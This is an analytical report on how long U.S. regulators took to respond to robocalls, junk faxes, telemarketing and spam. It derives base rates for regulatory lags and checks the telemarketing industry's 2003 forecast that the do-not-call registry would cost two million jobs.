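Carriers that got extra time to install the system had to run a program against illegal robocalls in the meantime. The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021 to keep track of these carriers, according to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Every carrier must now file its business details and its plan for preventing illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company missing from the database, so removal cuts a carrier off from the network.

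The 2021 deadline did not cover gateway carriers, the first American companies to receive calls from abroad. In 2022 the FCC extended its requirements to them and set a deadline of 30 June 2023 for authentication. In 2023 it gave the first intermediate carrier on a call's route until the end of that year to start authenticating calls that arrived unsigned.

### Two years or fourteen?

The year 2007 is a reasonable starting point for the return of robocalls, because internet calling was already cheap and legislators had recognized the problem. The House of Representatives passed a bill against deceptive spoofing that June. The date is a judgment, since no single event marks the return. Websites were selling spoofing to the public by 2004, and starting then would add three years to every lag below.

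| Response | Date in force | Years since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC requires written agreement to recorded sales calls | September 2009 | 2 |
| Congress prohibits deceptive spoofing | December 2010 | 3 |
| Congress passes the TRACED Act | December 2019 | 12 |
| Carriers must authenticate calls | June 2021 | 14 |
| Gateway carriers must authenticate calls | June 2023 | 16 |

The formal lag was 2 years, but 14 years is the better figure for forecasting how long regulators take to find a remedy that fits a new abuse. The 2009 rule meets the national-rule milestone because it was national, binding and specifically about recorded sales calls. However, the FTC wrote it mainly for companies calling their own customers, and the abuse that grew after 2007 came from people who ignored consent rules and hid behind the numbers they displayed. The 2021 requirement was the first to make carriers check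 those numbers.

The lag to a first local rule has no useful meaning here, since many states had restricted recorded calls decades earlier.

Technology accounts for part of the 14 years. The engineers who designed STIR did not publish the main standard for signing calls until 2018, so Congress could not have ordered carriers to use it in 2009. Once Congress acted, carriers had 18 months to comply. But in 2004 the FTC had already recommended authentication as the first step against spam, and an earlier legal deadline might well have produced a telephone standard sooner. The lack of a standard is a better explanation for why the 2010 act did not require call signing than for why engineers and carriers then took eight years to produce a standard.

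### Why a genuine number can belong to a swindler

Authentication checks whether a caller has the right to use a number, and a scammer can have that right. For example, a company could lease 10,000 numbers from a carrier under its registered name and use them to sell fake health insurance. The carrier knows its customer and assigned the numbers itself, so it can truthfully give every call an A-level attestation. In October 2025 the FCC acknowledged that authentication can show whether a number is false, but often not who is calling.

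Robocallers commonly lease phone numbers. Saunders and Frascella report that scam callers increasingly rent large blocks of numbers and sometimes use a different one for each call, which defeats software that blocks numbers with a bad record. Authentication gave scammers another reason to lease numbers because it made spoofing riskier.

Other scammers get A-level attestations they do not deserve. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had taken its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

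The proposal of May 2026 collects evidence that such grades are common:

- Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls carried an A.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B.
- Transaction Network Services, which analyzes calls for carriers, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8 percent of them, and smaller carriers to 57 percent.

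The third finding is the clearest sign of misconduct or carelessness, because nobody can have a right to an invalid number. The 48 percent figure is harder to interpret because it includes both false grades and truthful ones given to swindlers who leased their numbers. Stricter grading would reduce only the false grades.

The system still helps investigators. A signature identifies the carrier that vouched for a call, so they can question that company even when the caller has disappeared. Carriers also use the grades in software that labels and blocks suspicious calls, though false grades make that software less accurate.

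### Did the number of calls fall?

The most widely quoted count comes from YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software and extrapolates from the calls its users receive. It estimates that Americans received more than 58 billion robocalls in 2019, before the TRACED Act took effect, and roughly 50 to 55 billion a year from 2021 on, including 52.5 billion in 2025.

U.S. consumers received 48.7 billion robocalls in the year to June 2026, 3.8 billion fewer than in calendar year 2025. Both totals include the second half of 2025, so the whole difference is between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Monthly volumes have been rising since October 2025, so they must have dropped in the middle of that year and then risen part of the way back. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives the latest monthly figure, which is higher than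 the average of about 4.06 billion for the year to June.

These are one company's estimates, and they include wanted calls such as appointment reminders and school closings. Saunders and Frascella put scam robocalls at over a billion a month in 2021 and 2022, perhaps a quarter of all robocalls at the time. Changes in the number of wanted calls could therefore mask a large drop or a rise in scams. The estimates are good enough to show that total volume did not collapse after June 2021, but they are poor evidence about fraud.

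Complaint figures were more encouraging until 2025. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls and related abuses from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But complaints to the do-not-call registry rose about 26 percent nationally in 2025, after years of decline, according to KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*.

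Complaints are not a reliable enough count of the abuse for their several-year fall to pass the two-year test for effective enforcement. About 70 percent of Americans do not answer calls from numbers they do not recognize, according to Saunders and Frascella, and people who never hear a swindler's pitch have less to report. Complaints also rose again in 2025, and YouMail's totals show no lasting fall of similar size. Robocalls are therefore best treated as an open case, with a lag to effective enforcement of at least 19 years, counted from 2007.

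### Fines that nobody paid

Authorities did not regularly collect penalties, which could have marked effective enforcement despite the disagreement over call volumes. In March 2019 the Wall Street Journal obtained the FCC's records and reported that the agency had ordered telemarketers and robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015. The government had collected $6,790 of that, or about a dollar for every $31,000. The FTC had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion in court judgments it had won since 2004, or about 8 percent.

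The FCC has a poor record of collecting its fines for several reasons. It cannot sue to collect them itself and must ask the Justice Department to do so. Many offenders are abroad, bankrupt or operating through companies with no assets. The fines are also very large, because the FCC bases them on the number of calls, and making more calls costs the offender little. In March 2021 it fined two Texas telemarketers $225 million for about a billion calls. That was about 23 cents a call, but the total was far more than most small companies could pay.

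The Journal's totals predate the TRACED Act, which made it easier for the FCC to impose fines but did little about violators who couldn't pay. Saunders and Frascella wrote in 2022 that the government still rarely collected. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on jury trials makes collection even slower. Removal from the database is a stronger threat because other carriers must then refuse the removed carrier's calls, and it loses its business whether or not it pays a fine.

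### Progress, according to whom?

The FCC and the large carriers describe a system that works but needs stricter enforcement. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC calls its rules a joint effort against illegal calls at every point on their route. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, told the agency that authentication was an important part of a layered defense, though not all companies applied it consistently. Verizon asked the FCC to focus on the carriers that abuse the system. One FCC commissioner was more critical, writing in May 2026 that inconsistent use had produced "uneven results" and left room for scammers.

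Consumer groups think the FCC's rules target the wrong thing. Saunders and Frascella object that a carrier could comply by having procedures against illegal calls, even if the procedures didn't work. They want carriers to pay for fraudulent traffic they knew or should have known about. They say carriers have a financial reason to accept this traffic, because they earn money on answered calls.

The evidence on individual carriers supports them. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a carrier that investigators had repeatedly identified as a source of scam robocalls. The investigators told the carriers that took SK Teleco's traffic, but those carriers kept taking it. The offenders also seem easy to identify. David Frankel, who runs the telephone company ZipDX, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls the company analyzed, and 45 accounted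 for 90 percent. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026. Frankel's sample may not represent all illegal calls, but even if the true number of offending carriers were ten times higher, regulators would need to watch only a few hundred companies.

The large carriers reply, fairly, that they serve the people who receive the calls, and Saunders and Frascella accept that these carriers try to block illegal ones. The dispute is mainly about the companies in the middle, which are paid by volume and have no relationship with either the scammer or the victim.

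Loss estimates are little help in judging progress. Saunders and Frascella cite almost 60 million victims and over $29 billion in losses for 2021. In 2025 Americans lost nearly $2 billion to scam robocalls and texts, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*. These figures don't show how much losses fell, because the larger one extrapolates from a survey and the smaller one probably counts only losses that victims reported. The average loss to a scam call was $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), which nevertheless describes unwanted calls as declining.

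### What regulators did and proposed in 2026

Most of the FCC's recent work has concerned who may use the telephone network. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) extended its certification requirements to internet-calling companies that get numbers directly from the numbering system. Robocallers had been exploiting the spread of such companies to evade authentication and call tracing. In January 2026 the FCC published a final rule for its Robocall Mitigation Database. According to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026), carriers must recertify their filings every year and face base penalties of $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for a late update.

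Larger changes were still proposals in early December. In April the FCC asked what carriers should have to find out about their customers. In May it proposed that every carrier investigate the carriers whose calls it accepts. It would have to collect proof of a real business address for each of those carriers, the names of anyone owning 10 percent or more, and any investigations in the past five years. It would also have to verify this information, monitor the traffic, and refuse service to a likely source of illegal calls. The existing rule requires only reasonable and effective steps against a "high volume" of illegal traffic, and the proposal would remove the "high volume" qualification. The proposal would also write the A, B and C grades into the FCC's rules and specify what counts as verifying a customer's right to a number.

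In July the FCC proposed ways to keep removed carriers from returning to the database under new names. In September it proposed a scorecard of how well carriers deal with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). A published score would at last give regulators a measure that does not depend on complaints or a private company's estimates.

The attorneys general of nearly every state have pushed the FCC to do more. In the 1970s states passed their own laws because the FCC would not act. Now they mostly ask the FCC to act, because only a federal agency can cut a carrier off from the national network. In July, 49 attorneys general asked it to stop scammers from getting legitimate numbers (Ingram, 2026, *CT, NY attorneys general ask federal government to crack down on robocalls*). In September they backed stricter checks between carriers.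 *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists the changes to the database that they sought in November. They want the FCC to check every filing before it lists a carrier, demand evidence that the company is solvent, publish the old filings of companies it has removed, and require carriers to promise to answer tracing requests within 24 hours.

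The demand for evidence of solvency addresses the problem of unpaid fines, because a company with assets has something to lose. The most likely objection is that the requirement would also make things harder for honest start-ups.

The states have also investigated carriers. In 2025 a joint task force sent warning letters to 37 small carriers that had neglected their duties, and later turned to four of the largest companies in the middle of the chain. In late October 2026 the FCC ordered six of the 37 to correct their failings or risk losing access to the network. On 19 November it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, citing national security as well as robocalls (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

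Even without a court challenge, the proposed checks between carriers would take effect at least twelve months after the FCC published a final rule. Carriers would then have six more months to review the companies they already deal with. If the FCC published the rule on the last day of 2026, these reviews could still be under way in the middle of 2028, 21 years after the start of the count.

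## What base rates do these cases give?

The dates of the five abuses support two estimates of the chance that a national rule takes effect within five years of an abuse emerging, about 26 percent and about 8 percent. Both use the same lags and differ only in how they treat time.

### The dates side by side

Lags are in years from emergence. For open cases the table gives the minimum lag.

| Abuse | Emergence | First local rule | National rule | Effective enforcement | Lag to local rule | Lag to national rule | Lag to enforcement |
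|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales calls | 1976 | 1978 | 1992 | Unknown | 2 | 16 | 16 or more (open) |
| Junk faxes | 1986 | 1989 | 1992 | 2007 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Live sales calls | 1965 | 1989 | 2003 | 2003 | 24 | 38 | 38 |
| Spam | 1994 | 1997 | 2004 | 2011 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Returning robocalls | 2007 | Not meaningful | 2021 | Not yet | – | 14 | 19 or more (open) |

Live sales calls fit this scheme worst. A literal reading of the test for emergence would put the start date in the 1920s, but the table uses 1965, when California's regulators rejected McDaniel's complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing Regulation*, no single law created the do-not-call registry, so the end date is also a choice. The table uses 1 October 2003, the day sellers first had to obey the registry. The first local rule is Oregon's directory mark of 1989, though Florida's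 list may be two years older.

For the returning robocalls, the table uses the 2021 authentication requirement and not the FTC's 2009 rule.

Nobody published a count of recorded sales calls after the 1992 ban, so it is unknown when enforcement began to work, if it ever did. Enforcement cannot have worked before the ban, because the calls were still common then, so the case counts as open after 16 years.

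The average lag to a national rule is 16.8 years, the median is 14, and the shortest is 6. The first local rules came after 2 or 3 years in three of the four cases with a usable date, and after 24 years in the fourth, live sales calls.

### A constant yearly rate

The five abuses went a total of 16 + 6 + 38 + 10 + 14 = 84 years without a national rule before each got one. If an abuse without a rule has the same chance of getting one every year, the rate is 5/84, or about one rule for every 17 years without one. The total counts each abuse separately, so 1988 counts three times because recorded calls, faxes and live sales calls all lacked a national rule that year.

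For no rule to arrive in *t* years, every short stretch of that time has to pass without one. Multiplying those chances together gives an exponential, and the chance of a rule within *t* years is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-5t/84}.$$

For five years, the exponent is −25/84, or about −0.298. This gives a 74.3 percent chance of no rule and about a 26 percent chance of a rule.

Five rules are little evidence for a rate, and the formula treats 5/84 as if it were known exactly. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, average over all the rates that might have produced the record. If *S* events occurred in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years becomes

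$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}.$$

With five events in 84 years, the formula gives a 0.749 probability of no rule, so the chance of a rule is 25 percent. When the observer fixed the period in advance, the formula adds one to *S*, which would give 29 percent. Here each waiting period ended when a rule arrived, so 25 percent fits better.

The averaging hardly changes the central figure, but it shows how uncertain that figure is. The middle 90 percent of possible rates runs from about 0.023 to 0.109 a year, which gives a five-year chance of 11 to 42 percent. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

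### Counting the cases that made the deadline

The other estimate asks only whether each abuse got a national rule within five years. None did. Taken literally, zero out of five means that a quick response is impossible, which is too strong a conclusion from five cases. The usual correction adds imaginary cases to both sides. Adding half a case to each gives

$$\frac{0 + 0.5}{5 + 1} \approx 0.083,$$

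or about 8 percent.

The estimate depends on the choice to add half a case to each side. Laplace's rule of succession adds a whole case instead. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) states that if all *n* observed instances share a feature, the chance that the next one shares it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five slow responses and no fast ones, the rule gives a 6/7 chance that the sixth will be slow and a 14 percent chance that it will be fast.

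*Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts from 50 percent before any evidence. It recommends a lower starting point, taken from comparable cases or common sense. Adding half a case also starts from 50 percent, but evidence then shifts the estimate faster. The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, an assumption that a commenter raises in *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*. This prior is attractive because it gives the same answer whether one works in probabilities or odds.

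The count is even less certain than the rate because there are so few cases. The same half-case assumption gives a 90 percent range from almost zero to about 31 percent.

### Why the estimates disagree

The constant-rate estimate treats a rule that arrived in year 14 as evidence about year 2. The count ignores everything after the deadline, so a lag of 6 years and a lag of 38 are the same to it. The gap between them closes quickly with a longer deadline:

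| Deadline after emergence | Constant rate | Count with half a case added to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 26% | 8% |
| 10 years | 45% | 42% |
| 15 years | 59% | 58% |
| 20 years | 70% | 75% |

The disagreement is therefore only about the first few years. Of the 84 years of waiting, 25 fell within the first five years of a case, and all five rules took effect in the other 59. This could be luck, because even at a constant rate of 5/84 per year, all five abuses would get past their fifth year without a rule about 23 percent of the time.

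A slow start is also likely because somebody has to notice the abuse, complain to a body with power over it, and persuade legislators or commissioners, who then need time to write a rule. Even the fax ban, the quickest of the five rules, took six years. The true chance of a rule within a new abuse's first five years is therefore probably below 26 percent.

This reasoning implies that a rule becomes more likely later on. At a constant rate, an abuse that has already waited five years would still have a 26 percent chance of a rule in the next five. If only the 59 later years count, the rate is 5/59 per year and the chance is 35 percent.

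### How open cases enter

All five abuses eventually got a national rule, so the estimates above include no cases still waiting for one. Junk faxes reached effective enforcement after 21 years, live sales calls after 38 and spam after 17. Robocalls have gone 19 years without effective enforcement, and recorded sales calls went at least 16.

In the constant-rate estimate, an open case adds its years of waiting to the total but no event. The three closed cases waited 76 years. The open cases bring the total to 111 years, still with three events, so the chance of effective enforcement within five years is

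$$1 - e^{-15/111} \approx 13\%.$$

Leaving the open cases out would raise it to 18 percent.

The count uses an open case only if it has already lasted past the deadline. Neither robocalls nor recorded calls reached effective enforcement within five years, so both count as failures. The result is again zero out of five, which gives an estimate of 8 percent. With a 20-year deadline, neither open case is usable, since either might have ended in year 20. Of the three remaining cases, only spam met the deadline, so the estimate is 1.5/4, or 38 percent. The constant-rate estimate for 20 years is 42 percent.

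One could also argue that recorded calls never stopped, and that the robocalls of 2007 were the same abuse with cheaper equipment. The calls would then form a single case that began in 1976 and is still open after 50 years. On that count, three events in 126 years give an 11 percent chance of effective enforcement within five years.

### First local rules

For first local rules, the count gives the higher estimate instead of the lower one. Four rules in 2 + 3 + 24 + 3 = 32 years give a 46 percent chance of a rule within five years, while the count gives 3.5/5, or 70 percent. Excluding live sales calls raises these figures to 85 and 88 percent. The higher figures are the better guide for an abuse that arrives with a new technology, because live sales calls involved no new machine or sudden surge to alarm legislators.

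A first local rule is an easy milestone to reach, because only one of the fifty state legislatures has to act. Its date is a poor guide to when most people get protection.

### Moving the dates

Several of the dates are judgments. Changing them one at a time shows how much the five-year estimates depend on them:

| Change | Years of waiting | Constant rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 26% | 8% |
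| Recorded calls emerge in 1988, when they surged | 72 | 29% | 25% |
| Junk faxes emerge in 1989, when complaints made the news | 81 | 27% | 25% |
| Spam emerges in 1997 | 81 | 27% | 8% |
| Live sales calls emerge in 1977, the year of Baer's petition | 72 | 29% | 8% |
| Live sales calls emerge around 1925 | 124 | 18% | 8% |
| The 2009 rule counts as the national rule for robocalls | 72 | 29% | 25% |
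| Live sales calls left out | 46 | 35% | 10% |
| All four later starting dates together | 54 | 37% | 42% |

Most of these choices barely change the constant-rate estimate, because they alter the total wait by only a few years. Leaving out live sales calls matters more, because they account for 45 percent of that total. A good reason to leave them out is that the other four abuses each began when a new tool made contact cheaper, while live sales calls were an old practice that slowly grew more annoying. Without them, the lags are 6, 10, 14 and 16 years, which are much more consistent.

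Dropping live sales calls barely changes the count-based result, but the estimate triples if one case moves inside the five-year deadline. With a six-year deadline, junk faxes fall within it and the estimate rises from 8 to 25 percent, while the constant-rate estimate rises only from 26 to 30 percent. The 8 percent estimate also depends on junk faxes having emerged in 1986 and not a year or two later, so it should not carry much weight alone.

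For the first five years, a base rate of about 10 to 35 percent is defensible. The low end applies if responses need time to build up, and the high end applies if live sales calls are irrelevant.

### Are these five cases a fair sample?

The five rules took effect in three groups, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. One statute's rules on recorded calls and faxes took effect on the same day in December 1992. The do-not-call registry and the spam law took effect three months apart, and the same Congress voted for both. Robocall authentication followed on its own in 2021. If the record counts as only three independent events, the central estimate stays the same, but its 90 percent range widens from 11–42 percent to about 8–46 percent.

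The list also includes only abuses that eventually got a national rule, so the constant-rate estimate is too high. Nobody has compiled the abuses that never got one, so the size of the error is unknown. Adding two hypothetical abuses that each went 30 years without a national rule would lower the estimate from 26 to 16 percent.

The table can also omit quick responses, and the response to text-message advertising is probably one of them. In 2003 the FCC decided that the 1991 act's restrictions on autodialed calls also covered texts. Waller and colleagues report that a federal appeals court agreed in 2009, in a case about a text advertising a Stephen King mobile club. In 2014 they still described text spam as a growing concern, so the restriction came before much of the abuse. Text messages have no row in the table because the FCC reinterpreted an existing statute and didn't need a new one.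 Adding them as a sixth case with a one-year lag would raise the constant-rate estimate to 30 percent and the count to 21 percent. Courts no longer have to follow such reinterpretations, so this route is less reliable than it was.

These two errors are in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. As Dickinson argues, old law covers a great deal of misconduct without attracting attention, so there may well be many quick cases. But annoyances that no legislature ever regulated attract even less attention.

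Nearly all the evidence is American. Spam allows the best comparison with other countries, because it reached most rich countries at around the same time. Replacing the American lag of 10 years with Canada's 20, the longest foreign lag, lowers the constant-rate estimate only from 26 to 23 percent. But these countries watched one another, so their responses are not independent.

### Is slow rulemaking to blame?

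If agencies simply need many years to write a rule, the base rates should resemble the data on how long rulemaking takes. Those data vary widely, mostly because researchers start measuring at different points.

| Source | Rules | Clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | Mixed federal rules | First published notice | Median of 401 days |
| Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | First listing in the government's agenda of planned rules | About 2.5 years on average |
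| GAO | 16 major or otherwise significant rules | Start of work at the agency | About 4 years on average |
| GAO | Workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work at the agency | Over 7 years on average |

The shortest figure comes from the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which disputes the view that procedure has nearly paralyzed federal agencies. It found that 46.3 percent of the rules it examined took less than a year, and that long delays were specific to certain agencies. It measures time only from when an agency publishes a notice, so it leaves out the months or years of preparation.

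Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that measured more of the rulemaking process but covered only the costliest rules. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years to complete one of these. Rules that began with an advance notice, which asks for views before an agency proposes anything, took 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. The extra step may not cause the delay, because agencies may use it for rules they expect to be contentious. Completion times also rose, with costly rules finished in 2016 taking 3.8 years, compared with an average of 2.4, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, a magazine article on the study.

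None of GAO's 16 rules came from the FCC or the FTC. GAO chose them from rules that agencies had finished, so it missed the ones they abandoned. GAO's older *Bureau of Land Management and Forest Service* shows how much this can matter. It covers significant Forest Service rules as of July 1997. The three completed rules took from just over two years to five. Three more had been in progress for six to almost ten years, and the agency had withdrawn another three after eight months to almost nine years. The completed rules average under five years, but all three still in progress had already taken longer.

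Even the longer averages account for little of the wait for rules on unwanted calls, faxes and email. The FCC's rules on recorded calls and faxes took effect one year after the 1991 act. The do-not-call registry took 21 months from the FTC's proposal to the first day of enforcement, and carriers had 18 months to introduce authentication after Congress ordered it. The spam law took effect about two weeks after the president signed it. These periods add up to a little over 5 of the 84 years. Counting the registry from November 1999, when the FTC opened its review, raises the total to between 7 and 8 years. Either way, more than 90 percent of the wait came before anyone with the power to act had seriously begun.

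Faster or slower rulemaking would therefore change these base rates only a little. If each of the five rules had taken GAO's average of four years to write, the constant-rate estimate would fall from 26 to about 22 percent. Agencies can also act faster by skipping public comment if they have "good cause", such as an urgent crisis. GAO reported in August 2026 that agencies had cited this exception for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed.

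Recent court decisions could matter more by discouraging agencies from starting to write rules. According to *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025), some observers saw two Supreme Court rulings from 2022 and 2024 as "ringing blows" to federal rulemaking. An agency that expects to lose in court may prefer to wait for Congress. In the five cases, the slow part was already the wait for Congress or for a decision to act.

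An order from outside the agency can shorten the time before rulemaking begins. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration began most rules within two years of a mandate from Congress or a safety recommendation. The FCC was under no such order when it received Baer's petition.

### Lags outside communications

Comparable figures for other technologies are scarce, and the best American ones concern dangers at work. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took between 15 months and 19 years to issue a standard. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and demanding judicial review. The Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor and health, reported an average of 7 years and 9 months, with more than a quarter of the standards taking over ten years. These times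 are measured from when OSHA began work, and workers had usually faced the danger for some time by then. The full lag from emergence must be longer, and it may well match the 16.8-year average for the five communications cases.

OSHA's record also weakens the explanation that regulators responded slowly to unwanted calls because the calls were only a nuisance, since OSHA was slow to address a hazard that killed workers. The same committee document describes explosions of combustible dust in factories, which the Chemical Safety Board, the agency that investigates industrial accidents, had recommended a rule to address. Two years after the recommendation, an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers, and three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule.

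The only direct comparison between two technologies suggests that responses are getting faster. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimates that the European Union moved from widespread discussion of principles to proposed regulation about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. It describes this speed as a risk, because weak early rules can give a false sense of security. If every stage were twice as fast, then assuming a constant rate, the estimated chance of a national rule within five years would rise from 26 to 45 percent. But the comparison covers only the time to a proposal, and in the five older cases, many proposals failed before a binding rule took effect.

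## How far do industry predictions overshoot?

While regulators decide whether to act, sellers predict how much a rule will hurt them, and technology companies predict how soon they will fix the abuse themselves. People in both groups also predict when new rules or penalties will arrive. Anyone forecasting the response to AI agents has to decide how far to believe such predictions. Several from older cases can now be checked because their dates have passed.

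The overshoot ratio is the predicted quantity divided by the quantity later observed, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If a trade group predicts 900 lost jobs and 300 disappear, the ratio is 3. For penalties, the ratio is the amount predicted divided by the amount imposed. For promises about speed and predictions of a new rule's date, it is the time taken divided by the time promised or predicted, so a cure promised in two years that takes six also scores 3.

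### Two million lost jobs

When the FCC adopted its do-not-call rule in June 2003, the American Teleservices Association, a telemarketing trade group, said the changes would put 2 million Americans out of work, according to Chief Marketer's *The Do-Not-Call Free-for-All*. Tim Searcy, the association's executive director, told Salon (2003) that the job losses would happen more or less instantly.

Estimates of the workforce's size varied. Fox News reported the association's forecast as 2 million of 6.5 million jobs, while The Washington Times (2004) reported it as 2.5 million of 6 million. The Direct Marketing Association expected the registry to eliminate 25 to 50 percent of more than 4 million jobs, or 1 to 2 million, and the same share of more than $100 billion in sales. Those figures come from *There's No Call to Celebrate the Telemarketer Registry*, an opinion article by Milberg, the president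 of a telemarketing company.

Searcy told the Sun Journal that telemarketers made 104 million calls a day and the registry would put 60 million telephone numbers off limits, so about a third of employees would lose their jobs. This reasoning compares calls with telephone numbers. It would be sounder to compare the 60 million with the country's 166 million residential numbers, which gives 36 percent. Even then, jobs would fall in proportion only if the people who registered had been buying as much as everyone else and the whole industry called strangers at home.

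Much of the industry did other work. By Searcy's own count, 4.1 million of the 6.5 million made only outgoing calls, and companies could still call other businesses and recent customers. Gross's *Telemarketers' last stand* quotes the head of Precision Response, a call-center company with 12,000 telephone staff, calling the forecast "ludicrous". Four-fifths of the company's work was answering calls.

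### How many telemarketers were there?

The best check is an annual government survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* gives the last count before the registry, and other editions of the survey give the years around it:

| Count | Telemarketers employed |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 485,650 |
| 2002 | 419,740 |
| May 2003 | 404,150 |
| May 2004 | 410,360 |
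| May 2005 | 400,860 |
| May 2006 | 385,700 |
| May 2007 | 354,000 |
| May 2011 | 258,060 |

The predicted job loss was five times the number of telemarketers in the country, so it would have been about five times too high even if all of them had lost their jobs.

The first count after the registry took effect was slightly higher than the one before. But each count pools about three years of survey responses, so a sudden collapse would take time to appear in full. The May 2006 count is the first based entirely on responses from after the registry began. It is 18,450, or 4.6 percent, lower than the May 2003 count. The predicted loss of two million is about 108 times as large.

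That ratio combines two errors. The association's workforce of 6.5 million was 16 times the official one, and its predicted loss of 31 percent was 6.7 times the observed 4.6 percent. Part of the first error comes from differing definitions. The Bureau counts employees whose occupation is selling by telephone and leaves out the self-employed, while the trade groups counted everyone in the industry. In New York State, according to the Sun Journal, the industry employed about 300,000 people, of whom around 100,000 sold over the phone. Comparing percentages is therefore fairer.

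The 6.7 is uncertain, for several reasons:

- Extending the comparison to May 2007 gives a fall of 12.4 percent and a ratio of 2.5.
- A separate survey of households, which counts only full-time employees, found 114,000 telemarketers in 2003 and 93,000 in 2004, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2025). That is a fall of 18 percent and a ratio of 1.7. The same survey found 65,000 in 2006 and 110,000 in 2007, so its yearly changes are mostly noise.
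- The number of telemarketers had already fallen by 81,500 between 1999 and May 2003, more than the 50,150 it lost in the next four years. The registry may have caused little or none of the later decline, in which case the ratio has no upper limit.

A range from 1.7 to 6.7 is reasonable for the share of jobs lost, and the true figure is more likely to be above it than below it. The unemployment rate provides a check that does not depend on the definition of a telemarketer. New York State's chief economist told the Sun Journal that losing 2 million jobs would push national unemployment from 6.4 to 7.7 percent, but unemployment fell over the following year.

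### The layoffs that did happen

Some firms were badly hurt. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, laid off 4,000 telemarketers in March 2004 and closed call centers in four states, blaming the registry. DialAmerica, the largest privately held telemarketer, cut 162 jobs in Tennessee. Interactive Teleservices, an Ohio firm, planned a call center in Panama and expected to have as many workers abroad as at home within two years. The MCI and DialAmerica cuts total 4,162 jobs, which is an incomplete count of the losses but far below 2 million.

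Predictions about sales are harder to judge. Telemarketing to consumers brought in $106.6 billion in 2003, 6 percent more than in 2002, but the registry was in force for only the last three months of the year. Chief Marketer's *A Call for Education*, written around the registry's second anniversary, found companies spending more on telephone campaigns even as call centers closed. It also mentioned a marketing report that estimated a massive decline in telemarketing sales, so the Direct Marketing Association may have been less wrong about revenue than about jobs.

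The registry had grown to 98 million numbers by August 2005, well beyond the size the forecast assumed. By Searcy's proportional reasoning, that should have eliminated over 3 million jobs. Searcy told Kongshaug (2005), in *Do-Not-Call List a Success ... Even for Telemarketers*, that the industry had been "a lot more resilient than we originally expected".

The most likely reason is that people who signed up had seldom bought anything from a telemarketer. Removing them from call lists saved salespeople time, as some experts had told Fox News before the registry began. Rotfeld (2004) considered the same possibility in *Do-not-call as the US Government's improvement to telemarketing efficiency*.

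The United States had 67,400 telemarketers in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, about a sixth of the number in 2003. The trade groups correctly predicted a decline, but it took two decades, and cheap foreign labor, the internet and automatic dialing are all likely causes. In June 2004, the president of Interactive Teleservices said that many people expected outbound calling to die within five years. Two years after that deadline, employers still had 258,060 telemarketers.

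### Who checks a lobbyist's number?

The American Teleservices Association was suing to stop the registry when it made its forecast. It had good reason to choose the largest number it could defend and little to lose if the number proved wrong, so the forecast is better read as a legal argument than as a best estimate.

Some estimates were lower. In September 2003, a reader wrote to a marketing newsletter that they had seen figures from 300,000 to 2 million lost jobs, according to Chief Marketer's *Letters to the Editor*. Salon, Fox News and the Sun Journal all reported 2 million. Even 300,000 would have been about three-quarters of all the telemarketers the government counted.

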